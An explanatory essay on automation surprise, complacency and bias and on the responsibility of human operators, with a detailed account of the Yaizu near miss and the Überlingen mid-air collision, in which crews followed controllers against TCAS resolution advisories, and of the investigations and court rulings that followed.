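# Automation surprise and the responsibility of human operators who act on automated advisories

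## What automated advisories ask of the people who receive them

An automated advisory is a warning or recommended action that a machine issues and a person may or may not act on. Airliners carry systems that warn of other aircraft, hospitals run software that flags dangerous prescriptions, and some cars alert drivers to take back control. In each case the designers have left the last step to an operator, the person who must act on the automation or supervise it. Psychologists and engineers study how well operators do this, while lawyers and philosophers ask what operators are responsible for when the outcome is bad.

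Suppose a pilot is flying level at night when an air traffic controller sees another aircraft at the same height on radar and tells the crew to descend. The pilot lowers the nose. A few seconds later, a synthetic voice in the cockpit calls "Climb, climb." It comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS, also called ACAS), which works independently of air traffic control and exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to calculate their distance and height. A TCAS command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed is called a resolution advisory (RA). The controller normally has no display of the RA and may well repeat the order to descend. The pilot now has contradictory instructions. The controller can see the wider traffic, but on a radar picture that may be several seconds old. TCAS has fresher data but does not take the controller's instruction into account. Its designers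 allowed about five seconds for the pilot to respond.

### Informing, recommending and acting

A pilot who had only a screen showing nearby traffic would have a different job, and an autopilot that flew the climb by itself would change the job again. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave designers a framework for such differences. They split the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

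The scale for the choice of action has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ only in how much it reports to the person, down to nothing at level 10.

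| What the automation does | Place in the model | Collision avoidance built this way | The pilot's remaining task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Acquiring and analysing information | A screen shows nearby aircraft and their heights | Spot the threat, choose a manoeuvre, fly it |
| Recommends | Levels 2 to 4 | A voice calls for a climb | Judge the advice, fly it |
| Acts unless vetoed | Level 6 | The autopilot counts down five seconds, then climbs | Cancel the climb in time if it is wrong |
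| Acts alone | Levels 7 to 10 | The autopilot climbs at once | Work out what has happened |

An RA belongs in the second row. TCAS does nearly all of the information gathering and analysis, selects a single manoeuvre, and leaves the pilot to carry it out. "Recommends" understates this, since an RA sounds like an order and comes without reasons. Researchers still disagree about how well levels of this kind predict what operators do in complex real plants, but the levels are useful for describing how work is divided between people and automation. They also help illustrate Parasuraman and colleagues' starting premise that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it.

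### Surprise, complacency and bias

The changed work brings its own mistakes, which are easier to tell apart in an everyday case than in a mid-air encounter. A hospital pharmacist uses software that checks every prescription and flags doses that look dangerous. The software has two modes, one for adults and one for children, and the same input has different effects in each. Overnight it reverts to adult mode. In the morning the pharmacist, unaware of the change, enters a child's prescription with a dose that is far too high, and no warning appears.

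When the pharmacist finds out, they experience an automation surprise, which means that the automation did something its operator did not expect or, as here, failed to do something the operator did expect. The term comes from research on airline cockpits. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) argue that the danger is highest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A pharmacy system that changes its own setting at midnight and shows the change in small grey type meets all three. Woods and Sarter also do not attribute such cases to human error or machine failure alone, because a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the setting and a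 device that treats the same input differently depending on the setting.

Automation complacency means checking the software's output less often than its real failure rate warrants. Suppose the software, even in the right mode, misses one dangerous dose in fifty. A sensible pharmacist would check some of the unflagged prescriptions by hand, and one who stops doing so after a quiet year is complacent. A missed dose does not prove complacency, though. A pharmacist who checks one prescription in ten, which may be the right number given their other work, will still let some dangerous doses through. An accusation of complacency is mostly hindsight unless the accuser has a figure for the failure rate and some idea of what else the pharmacist had to do.

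Automation bias concerns how the operator uses the output. A pharmacist shows this bias by relying on the software's flag, or its absence, instead of reading the patient's chart. If the pharmacist lets a dangerous dose through because no flag appeared, that is an omission error. A commission error occurs if the software wrongly recommends halving a correct dose and the pharmacist does so, even though the chart was available and would have exposed the mistake.

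These categories overlap. The child's overdose was an automation surprise, and also an omission error if the pharmacist was counting on the flag. Researchers had long treated complacency and bias as separate subjects when *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed a common explanation in terms of attention, noting that complacency appears when other manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. Surprise differs somewhat, since a careful and sceptical operator can suffer it too. None of the terms covers the opposite mistake of disregarding a correct advisory, as the pilot does by continuing to descend against a sound RA.

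### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why telling operators to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. Her paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

"Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. But the designer can make mistakes too, and the operator must still do whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. Automation removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that often nobody has thought about supporting. Most of these tasks involve watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

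Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the plant, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. At best the operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable, but if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator is supposed to judge by.

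Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job calls for more skill than usual and a lighter workload. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and sends it oscillating around the target. Skill and knowledge of the plant both fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Better automation makes takeovers rarer, so operators get less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training.

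Her argument draws on other people's studies, not all of which support less automation. In one study she cites, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or regular simulator practice where that is not possible. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant.

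Bainbridge's brief remarks on advice apply most directly to a pilot who receives a resolution advisory (RA). If an operator merely converts the computer's instruction into a movement of the controls, she writes, the computer might as well drive a more reliable mechanism. People who follow advice also react more slowly than people who work out the actions for themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. A pilot who must always obey an RA fits this description uncomfortably well, adding little except delay. A pilot expected to catch the occasional bad command needs time and information, but has only about five seconds and a voice saying "climb". Still, the pilot may be useful for having information the machine lacks, such as that the aircraft is close to stalling. Bainbridge gives another reason for keeping people in such systems, which is that the public will not accept dangerous ones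 without them.

### Four senses of "responsible"

If the pilot keeps descending and the aircraft collide, people will say the pilot was responsible, which can mean at least four things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity with a drunken sea captain, whose story Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. A court found him criminally responsible for negligence, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which can only mean that they caused the loss, because a storm can't be at fault or legally liable.

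*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) phrases these senses as questions: what made this happen, whose duty was it to do something about it, who must answer for it, and who is liable? Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) set out the conditions for each in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a framework by engineers, lawyers and philosophers that builds on Hart.

To cause the outcome, an actor or event need only be a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were enough to produce it. The pilot's descent, the controller's order, and the lack of any display of the resolution advisory on the controller's screen all meet this test.

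**Holding the role** means having tasks or duties that come with a job. Porter and colleagues add that a reasonable assignment should be clearly stated, suit the context, be within the person's ability, and not conflict with their other duties. A pilot's duties to obey both the controller and TCAS conflict when the two disagree, unless a rule establishes which comes first.

A person deserves moral blame for an outcome only if they were one of its causes, could in practice have acted otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. They must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

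**Legal liability** depends on the branch of law. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. A criminal conviction usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as the forbidden conduct. People can also be liable for harm they did not cause. *What's my role?* (2024) points to vicarious responsibility, and the standard example is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong.

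The conditions for blaming operators resemble what they need to do their job. Human oversight is a person's assigned task of monitoring an automated system and correcting or stopping it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. An overseer who lacks either one cannot prevent the harm and, by Porter and colleagues' conditions, does not deserve blame for it. The overseer may be blamed anyway, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

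### Investigations and trials

After a serious accident, different institutions address different senses of "responsibility". Safety investigators look for causes to prevent similar accidents. The international standard for aviation investigations, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, makes prevention the sole objective and rules out apportioning blame or liability. NHS England has advised patient-safety investigators not to write even the word "cause", because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think that worry is overstated, since having caused something is only one of several conditions for blame or liability.

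Investigators can name as many causes as they find. Woods and Sarter hold that accidents always have several contributors, each necessary but none sufficient alone, and that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" gains nothing. A court has the narrower job of deciding whether a particular defendant meets every condition of a particular offence or claim.

Investigators and courts can reach very different results. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, and 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. According to *Responsibility incorporated*, the courts imposed no penalty that seemed to match, because they could not identify any individual, on the ship or in the company, who was seriously enough at fault. The opposite can also happen, when investigators list a dozen contributors and a prosecutor charges the one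 person who was at the console. Neither result shows that the investigators or the court made a mistake. The two processes also affect each other. A claimant has to prove causation, among other things, so an investigator's findings are valuable to lawyers, and an operator who expects to be prosecuted has a reason to tell the investigator less.

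## Yaizu 2001 and Überlingen 2002: the controller and the collision warning gave opposite orders

In January 2001, off the Japanese coast near Yaizu, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 747 to descend, and seconds later TCAS issued a resolution advisory (RA) to climb. The crew kept descending and missed another airliner by tens of metres. Seventeen months later, over Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance, a Russian crew also followed the controller's order to descend instead of the RA to climb. Their aircraft collided with another, and 71 people died. TCAS coordinates the RAs it issues to two aircraft, but each crew hears only its own.

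### How TCAS works

TCAS finds other aircraft through their transponders, the radios that reply automatically to ground radar, so it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. It sends its own interrogation signals and calculates the distance from the delay before each reply. A directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the other aircraft's height. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the Überlingen collision, gives the system's range as up to 40 nautical miles (74 km) ahead and about 9,000 ft above and below.

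TCAS measures danger in time rather than distance, because ten miles between two airliners may be safe or may leave less than a minute, depending on how fast they are closing. Once a second it recalculates the time until their closest approach, which in the simplest case is the distance divided by the closing speed. The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots, so when they were 7.1 miles apart they had 36 seconds left.

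Above 20,000 ft, the collision warning system issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before a predicted conflict. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns amber. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, says the crew should then look for the other aircraft and prepare for an RA, but should not manoeuvre. The display is too imprecise to steer by, and the other crew would not know what the first crew was doing.

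The RA follows at about 35 seconds, and it is always a vertical manoeuvre. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers exchange data and select opposite directions, so one crew hears "Climb, climb" and the other "Descend, descend" at almost the same moment. On the vertical speed indicator, a green arc marks the rate to fly and a red arc marks the rates to avoid. The pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. The pilot should begin changing the vertical speed within five seconds, with an acceleration of about a quarter of g.

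The standard rate of climb or descent in response to a resolution advisory (RA) is 1,500 ft a minute, or 25 ft a second. After five seconds for the crew to respond, 30 seconds remain, in which one aircraft moves about 750 ft, less some 40 ft for building up to the full rate. If both crews obey, the gap is about 1,500 ft. If the other crew ignores its RA, the gap is half that. But if the other crew flies against its RA, in the same direction and at the same rate as the first aircraft, they gain no separation and still meet, only at a different height.

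If the aircraft are not separating fast enough, TCAS strengthens the command. "Increase climb" and "Increase descent" require 2,500 ft a minute, and the pilot has 2.5 seconds to respond. TCAS can also reverse a command, turning a climb into a descent, but only under conditions that neither encounter met.

### A near miss off Yaizu

On the afternoon of 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of Tokyo for Okinawa. Flight 958, a DC-10 of the same airline, was heading for Tokyo from Busan in South Korea at about 37,000 ft. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* reports 427 people on the first aircraft and 250 on the second. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller told flight 907 to descend. FlightGlobal wrote soon afterwards that there was little doubt controllers had confused the two call signs.

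TCAS then commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's captain took the controls and obeyed. The 747's captain, who already had the other aircraft in sight, kept descending. In a statement to investigators quoted in Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*, he said he thought he had too little thrust to pitch up and might stall, so he lowered the nose further.

The 747's captain was acting on information that the collision logic did not take into account, but he did not know that the DC-10's crew also had an order to descend. The DC-10's captain told investigators that the other aircraft seemed to be descending as his was, and that he could see the top of its fuselage. In daylight, with the DC-10 filling the right front window, the 747's captain managed to pass just beneath it. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, 88 passengers and 12 crew, according to The Japan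 Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001).

Accounts differ on how close the aircraft came. The 747's captain estimated the vertical gap at 10 metres, and early press reports used the same figure. In one of them, the journalist Andrzej Jeziorski also put the number of injured at only 30. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission put the vertical gap at 20 to 60 metres and the horizontal gap at 105 to 165 metres. Its figures deserve more weight than an estimate made by eye during a dive.

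The commission published its interim report in June 2001. According to The Japan Times's summary, the causes were communication mix-ups and manoeuvring against the collision warning, and the investigators asked the government to study how pilots react to such warnings. The commission published its final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

### The last fifty seconds over Überlingen

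On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 of Bashkirian Airlines was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 freighter operated for DHL was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. Both were at 36,000 ft in German airspace managed by controllers in Zurich, and their paths crossed at a right angle.

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat, supervised by an instructor on the right. The instructor was the airline's chief pilot and, in the BFU's view, the pilot in command. Behind them were a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot with no duties on this leg. They first noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display at 21:33:18 UTC, 27 miles away on the left, and spent over a minute trying to work out its position and height. At 21:34:36 the commander said he could see it. Two seconds later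 he read the height difference off the display, saying "it is showing us zero." In the Boeing, the copilot had just handed over the controls and gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

At 21:34:42 TCAS sounded "Traffic, traffic" in both aircraft. At 21:34:49 the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 ft and added, "expedite, I have crossing traffic." His transmission lasted almost eight seconds, and the Tupolev's instructor ordered the descent before it ended. At 21:34:56 the controller finished speaking, the Tupolev's commander pushed the control column forward, and TCAS gave the order "Climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "Descend, descend" in the Boeing. About two seconds later the Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and started down.

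At 21:34:59 the Tupolev's copilot said, "It says climb." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" The FAA's summary attributes that reply to the commander, but the BFU's text and the cockpit chart published with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* attribute it to the instructor. The difference matters because the instructor had the authority to settle the question.

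At 21:35:02 the commander pulled the column back and the descent stopped steepening. This may have been a late response to the RA, though the BFU thinks he was only adjusting the rate of descent. A second later the controller, who had received no answer, repeated his order more emphatically, which ended the discussion in the cockpit. At 21:35:05 the commander pushed forward again, and the instructor read the order back to Zurich.

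The Boeing's crew received "Increase descent" at 21:35:10. Its copilot, who was back in his seat, repeated the word "increase". At 21:35:13 the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their 2 o'clock position, ahead and to the right, at 36,000 ft. In fact it was at 10 o'clock and already about 400 ft lower. The instructor searched the wrong side of the sky and asked where it was. "Here, on the left," said the Tupolev's copilot. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's pilots reported a "TCAS descent", but the controller was dealing with another aircraft and did not hear them.

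At 21:35:24, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an "increase climb" command, and the copilot again said that the command was to climb. The commander began to ease the control column back five seconds before the collision and pulled hard in the last second, while the Boeing's captain pushed his fully forward. At 21:35:32, at 34,890 ft, the Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage, killing everyone on both aircraft.

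The Tupolev's TCAS computer stored data on both aircraft, and investigators read its memory chip. The heights below are rounded down to steps of 128 ft, and the descent rates are rounded to the nearest 100 ft per minute.

| Time (UTC) | Miles apart | Tupolev height and descent rate | Boeing height and descent rate | TCAS call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | 35,968 ft, 100 | 35,968 ft, level | "Traffic, traffic" in both |
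| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | 35,968 ft, 200 | 35,968 ft, level | "Climb" in the Tupolev, "Descend" in the Boeing |
| 21:35:04 | 5.5 | 35,840 ft, 1,100 | 35,968 ft, 400 | |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | 35,712 ft, 1,900 | 35,840 ft, 1,500 | "Increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 21:35:18 | 2.7 | 35,456 ft, 2,300 | 35,456 ft, 2,600 | |
| 21:35:25 | 1.4 | 35,200 ft, 1,900 | 35,200 ft, 2,400 | "Increase climb" in the Tupolev, a second earlier |
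| 21:35:31 | 0.2 | 34,944 ft, 1,800 | 34,944 ft, 2,400 | |

Because both aircraft descended, they gained no vertical separation. If either crew had stayed at 36,000 ft, the other would have passed roughly 1,100 ft below. BFU concludes that the controller's order, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the two RAs would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. BFU judged that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly, but a crew that obeys a coordinated advisory relies on the other crew to do the same.

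### Why TCAS did not reverse its commands

A reversal would have sent the Boeing up and the Tupolev down, and the Tupolev was already descending. The Japanese aircraft carried TCAS version 6.04a, which could reverse an RA only against an aircraft without TCAS. When both aircraft had TCAS, it could strengthen the original RAs but not reverse them, so no reversal was possible at Yaizu.

Both aircraft at Überlingen carried version 7.0, which could reverse a coordinated pair of commands. BFU lists four conditions, all of which had to hold:

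- The predicted gap at the closest approach had to be larger in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 ft.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 ft apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first RA.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the calculated collision.

The height condition prevented a reversal. The timing would have allowed one for more than 20 seconds, between the ninth second after the RA and the fourth before the collision. But the recorded heights never differed by more than one 128-ft step up to the collision, and the true difference was under 100 ft when "Increase climb" sounded. The logic would have reversed the advisories if a crew had flown the wrong way and got well clear of the other aircraft's level, but it did not do so when both aircraft descended at nearly the same height.

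The designers had set the conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which they feared would make pilots trust TCAS less. The worry was reasonable, because a crew that has just pushed the nose down on an urgent command may not respond well when told to climb ten seconds later. But the conditions left a gap in the protection, and engineers had drafted a change to the logic, known as CP 112, before the accident. When Eurocontrol reran the encounter with CP 112, TCAS reversed its commands, and the aircraft missed each other by a sufficient margin if the Boeing's crew followed the new command.

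A later form of the change went into version 7.1, which can reverse the commands when two aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction within 100 ft of each other. European rules required this version on existing airliners from December 2015. The system now copes better when one crew disobeys, but the other crew must still follow the first command and then the reversed one.

### The rules each crew had

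The rules in force in 2002 came from several bodies, and BFU found them incomplete and partly contradictory. The highest-level rules came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. Its operating procedures described TCAS as a system to "assist pilots" and preserved the right of captains to use "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. They did not cover cases where a controller and an RA gave opposite instructions. ICAO did publish a clear warning that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an RA, but BFU thought it was poorly placed, in an annex made up mostly of technical specifications for radio equipment.

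ICAO's rules were firmer for controllers, who were not to interfere with an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported an RA. Controllers depended on that report because no automatic link passed RAs to the ground. At Überlingen, the Boeing's report came 23 seconds after its RA because the captain was alone at the controls and Zurich and the Tupolev were using the frequency.

The manufacturer's guide for pilots, available in English and Russian, called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but it also required pilots to follow an RA that contradicted a controller unless they invoked emergency authority. The designers meant "backup" as a last safeguard that overrides everything before it, but the word can also mean a spare for use when the main system is missing.

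The Tupolev's flight manual leaned towards the second meaning. One passage described looking out and correctly carrying out all the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an "additional instrument". Another described TCAS as an aid if the crew lost contact with air traffic control. The table of responses to each RA was headed as a recommendation. Yet the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. At 21:34:56 the crew could not comply with all of this, because continuing to descend broke the prohibition and climbing or levelling off meant disobeying the controller. This was not a reasonable assignment by Porter and colleagues' test.

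The Boeing's crew had better guidance. Their operator's manual required them to start the manoeuvre immediately and never to fly opposite to an RA. They could disregard one only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and clearly had no need to deviate. Both pilots had practised RAs in a simulator, but their exercises had never included a controller who contradicted TCAS.

The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had advised in a 1998 leaflet that a pilot who received contradictory instructions should follow the RA. The leaflet had no legal force for either crew, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, was a member. The international rules became clear only after the accident.

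### Why the descent made sense to the Tupolev's crew

The Tupolev's crew were more likely to obey the controller because his order came first. They had been watching the other aircraft for a minute and a half, knew it was at their height, and had just heard the traffic advisory. BFU thinks they expected to have to act. When the controller told them to descend because of crossing traffic, it was natural to assume that he had seen the same danger and chosen a solution. They were already carrying out his order when the RA arrived. His second, more urgent order seemed to confirm the choice, and so did his statement that the other aircraft was at 36,000 ft, the level they were leaving. BFU assumes that without the earlier order they would have followed TCAS.

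The instructor gave no reasons beyond his five words. The BFU offers three possibilities without choosing between them: he may have had high expectations of the controller, doubted whether an RA justified departing from an instruction, or not known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way. The last would explain the most. A pilot who thought an RA concerned only his own aircraft would see "climb" and "descend" as two ways out of the same danger, and would sensibly pick one and stick to it. He would not realize that "climb" also meant the other aircraft was probably about to descend.

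Training had done little to make that second reading automatic. The crew had taken a TCAS course with an examination, but the airline had no TCAS-equipped simulator, and it said none of the pilots had ever experienced a TCAS warning in flight. Russia did not require TCAS for domestic flights. In the first half of 2002, the instructor had made four flights abroad with TCAS and the commander had made twelve.

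The crew had relied on the TCAS display to find the Boeing and establish its height, so a general distrust of automation does not explain why they followed the controller. In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' model, they used TCAS for information and left the choice of action to the controller. The BFU notes that no procedure provided for this use of the display, and considers it incompatible with the design of TCAS.

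They also could not check the answer by looking outside. At night and at high altitude, pilots have no reference for judging another aircraft's height or course. Two aircraft on a collision course stay at a constant bearing from each other, so the lights hardly move across the windscreen. By the time the other aircraft looks noticeably larger, it is too late to avoid it. BFU calculated that, seen from the Tupolev, the Boeing itself would have measured under 2 mm on a ruler held at arm's length when the RA sounded, and about 7 mm with eight seconds left.

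Only the copilot, who had no official function and was sitting behind his airline's chief pilot, kept raising the RA. The BFU describes a fairly steep authority gradient in the cockpit and suggests that the instructor's abrupt decision may have discouraged others from objecting. The evidence for this is thin, because a few seconds of speech reveal little about what anyone was afraid to say. The recording does show that the copilot spoke up at once and again 25 seconds later, and that nobody took up the point.

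Another rule may have made descending feel right. Under Russia's published right-of-way procedures, a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same level was to descend, and the Boeing was on the left. These procedures did not apply over Germany, and BFU does not include them among its possible reasons. But descending was a lawful and familiar response to an aircraft in that position in the airspace where the crew did most of their flying.

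### One controller, two workstations

The controller who gave the order was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace that night. The roster provided two controllers, but at about 21:15 his colleague had gone to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. Controllers had arranged this among themselves for years when traffic was light, and management knew of and tolerated it. The remaining controller had one assistant, who was not qualified to control traffic.

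Technicians were reorganising the upper airspace sectors on the computer system that night, so the radar displays ran in a fallback mode. This mode raised the required separation from 5 miles to 7. It also removed the visual conflict alert, a warning on the radar screen that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller remembered the 7-mile separation but did not realise that the alert was gone. This automation surprise was hard to detect because nothing on the screen distinguished a missing alert from a sky without conflicts. He and his colleague had not read the notices about the work, which their duties required them to do. However, the notices did not explain how the work would affect their equipment.

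An audible alert was still working and sounded once, at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. It would have helped little by then, because the controller had already given his order and could not have known about the RA.

The controller was occupied with a third aircraft, a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. To handle it, he had to roll his chair to the neighbouring workstation, which had its own radio frequency and a radar picture on a different scale. He also tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen, but the technicians had switched off the main telephone system at 21:23, with his consent, and the backup system had a fault.

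The telephone outage also kept controllers who had seen the danger from reaching him. A conflict alert went off at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision, and controllers there tried eleven times to call Zurich. The main system was technically working again from 21:34:37, but nobody had told the Zurich controller, who left the last calls unanswered. Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but its rules required it to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom it could not reach. The BFU accepts the decision not to broadcast, partly because the crews may not have been listening to that frequency.

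The controller needed to order the descent by 21:33:49 to keep the required separation, but he gave the order a minute later. When he saw the Tupolev start down, he considered the problem solved and returned to the Airbus, which had called again. His radar refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. Even if he had been watching, he would have had only eight seconds before the collision to understand why both aircraft were descending and work out an order that would help.

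BFU finds that the controller misjudged his priorities and gave the Tupolev's crew a wrong position for the other aircraft. It considers three aircraft a manageable number and says air traffic control must be able to work without a conflict alert, which is only an additional safeguard. But it also finds that he could not safely perform all the tasks he had been given or had taken on. In May 2001 he had allowed two aircraft to come too close together while working without a second controller. The company responded with a half-hour discussion and a distance scale on the radar screens, and controllers continued to work alone at night.

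### Immediate and systemic causes

The BFU names two immediate causes. The controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were about to come too close, and ordered the descent when he could no longer guarantee the required separation. The Tupolev's crew followed this order and kept descending against the RA.

The report also identifies three systemic causes behind the immediate ones, where "immediate" refers to closeness to the collision, not degree of fault. First, regulators had introduced TCAS without properly integrating it into aviation, which left the rules and manuals inconsistent. Second, the Swiss air navigation company's management had failed to ensure that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night. Third, management had for years tolerated the custom of one controller working while the other slept.

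Eurocontrol commissioned a review from Chris Johnson, a professor in Glasgow, who thought the investigators should have traced the causes further back. His *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) notes that BFU recommended better planning of maintenance work and a telephone system that reroutes calls when it fails, but listed neither issue among the causes. The review also finds that BFU gave little insight into the risk assessment that should have come before such extensive technical work. BFU did record that the company's risk managers had not been told about the work, so they could not assess it.

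Johnson traces part of the problem to the timeline. BFU's summary of events covers the two cockpits and starts less than 14 minutes before the collision. He built a new timeline that included the controller and started when the night shift came on duty at 17:50. He then decided that this was still too late, because it left out the planning of the work. The starting point largely determines who appears in the timeline. The final fifty seconds involve two crews and one controller, but a timeline that begins with the planning also includes the managers who let the work go ahead without a second controller at the screens. Courts in Switzerland and Germany later had to decide which of these people and organisations were liable.

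## How courts divided responsibility for Yaizu and Überlingen

In both encounters a controller told a crew to descend, TCAS told the same crew to climb, and the crew descended. Japanese courts convicted the controllers. A Swiss court convicted managers, a German court held the German state liable, and Spanish courts ordered the makers of TCAS to pay the passengers' families. Part of the difference is procedural, since a criminal court can judge only the people prosecutors charge and a civil court can award damages only against the parties claimants sue. But the judges also disagreed about whose act it is when a pilot follows a controller's instruction against a resolution advisory (RA).

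### The Tokyo trials

Mainichi Shimbun reported that police had accused the captain of the Boeing 747 and two controllers over the near miss off Yaizu. Prosecutors did not pursue the captain because they lacked evidence, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*. They charged the trainee who gave the order and the supervising instructor with professional negligence resulting in injury.

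The two sides largely agreed on the facts. An alert on the radar screen had shown that the 747, flight 907, and the DC-10, flight 958, were converging at about 37,000 ft. The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, which was the best order available because the DC-10 was in level flight and could start descending sooner than the 747, which was still climbing. But the trainee said "907". The 747's copilot read back the order, including the flight number, and neither controller noticed the mistake. Half a minute later the instructor took over the radio and told flight "957", which did not exist, to descend.

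In *The Japan Airlines Near Miss and Criminal Justice*, an article in a Japanese law journal, Suzuki (2012) reviews the eleven contributing factors that accident investigators had identified. The radar alert normally gave three minutes' warning, but its software did not allow for planned turns, so the controllers got about one minute. Both had forgotten the DC-10 while trying to reach a third aircraft that was not answering. In a nine-minute stretch shortly before, the trainee had handled up to 14 aircraft and made 37 transmissions. The instructor had no training in supervising trainees.

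The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers on 20 March 2006. It held that breaking the rules of air traffic control is not automatically a crime, and that prosecutors had to show the order was actually dangerous. If the DC-10 had stayed level and the 747 had descended as instructed, they would have passed 1,000 ft apart. The rules at that height required separation of 2,000 ft vertically or five nautical miles horizontally. But 1,000 ft was already the standard below 29,000 ft and over the ocean, and Japan adopted it for higher airspace in 2005. On this reasoning, the order became dangerous only because the DC-10 also descended in response to an RA, and controllers had no display of RAs.

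The Tokyo High Court reversed the acquittal on 11 April 2008. The judges dismissed the scenario in which the DC-10 kept flying level as empty theory, reasoning that no crew would do that in such an emergency. They sentenced the trainee to one year in prison and the instructor, whose job was to catch the mistake, to 18 months, with both sentences suspended for three years.

To convict, the High Court also had to find that the controllers could have foreseen what happened. It reasoned that an RA will normally agree with a correct instruction. The correct instruction was for the DC-10 to descend, so the controllers could have expected an RA telling it to do so. The court also held that they had no firm reason to trust that the 747's captain would obey his own RA over their order. Within days, a Japanese aviation safety council objected in *Views on the Near-Miss Appeal Judgment and Future Activities*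 (2008) that no expert anywhere could follow this logic, because TCAS works independently of air traffic control. The Überlingen collision supports this objection, since the controller's order there would have worked on its own, but the RA told the same crew to do the opposite.

### The captain's choice as a link in the chain

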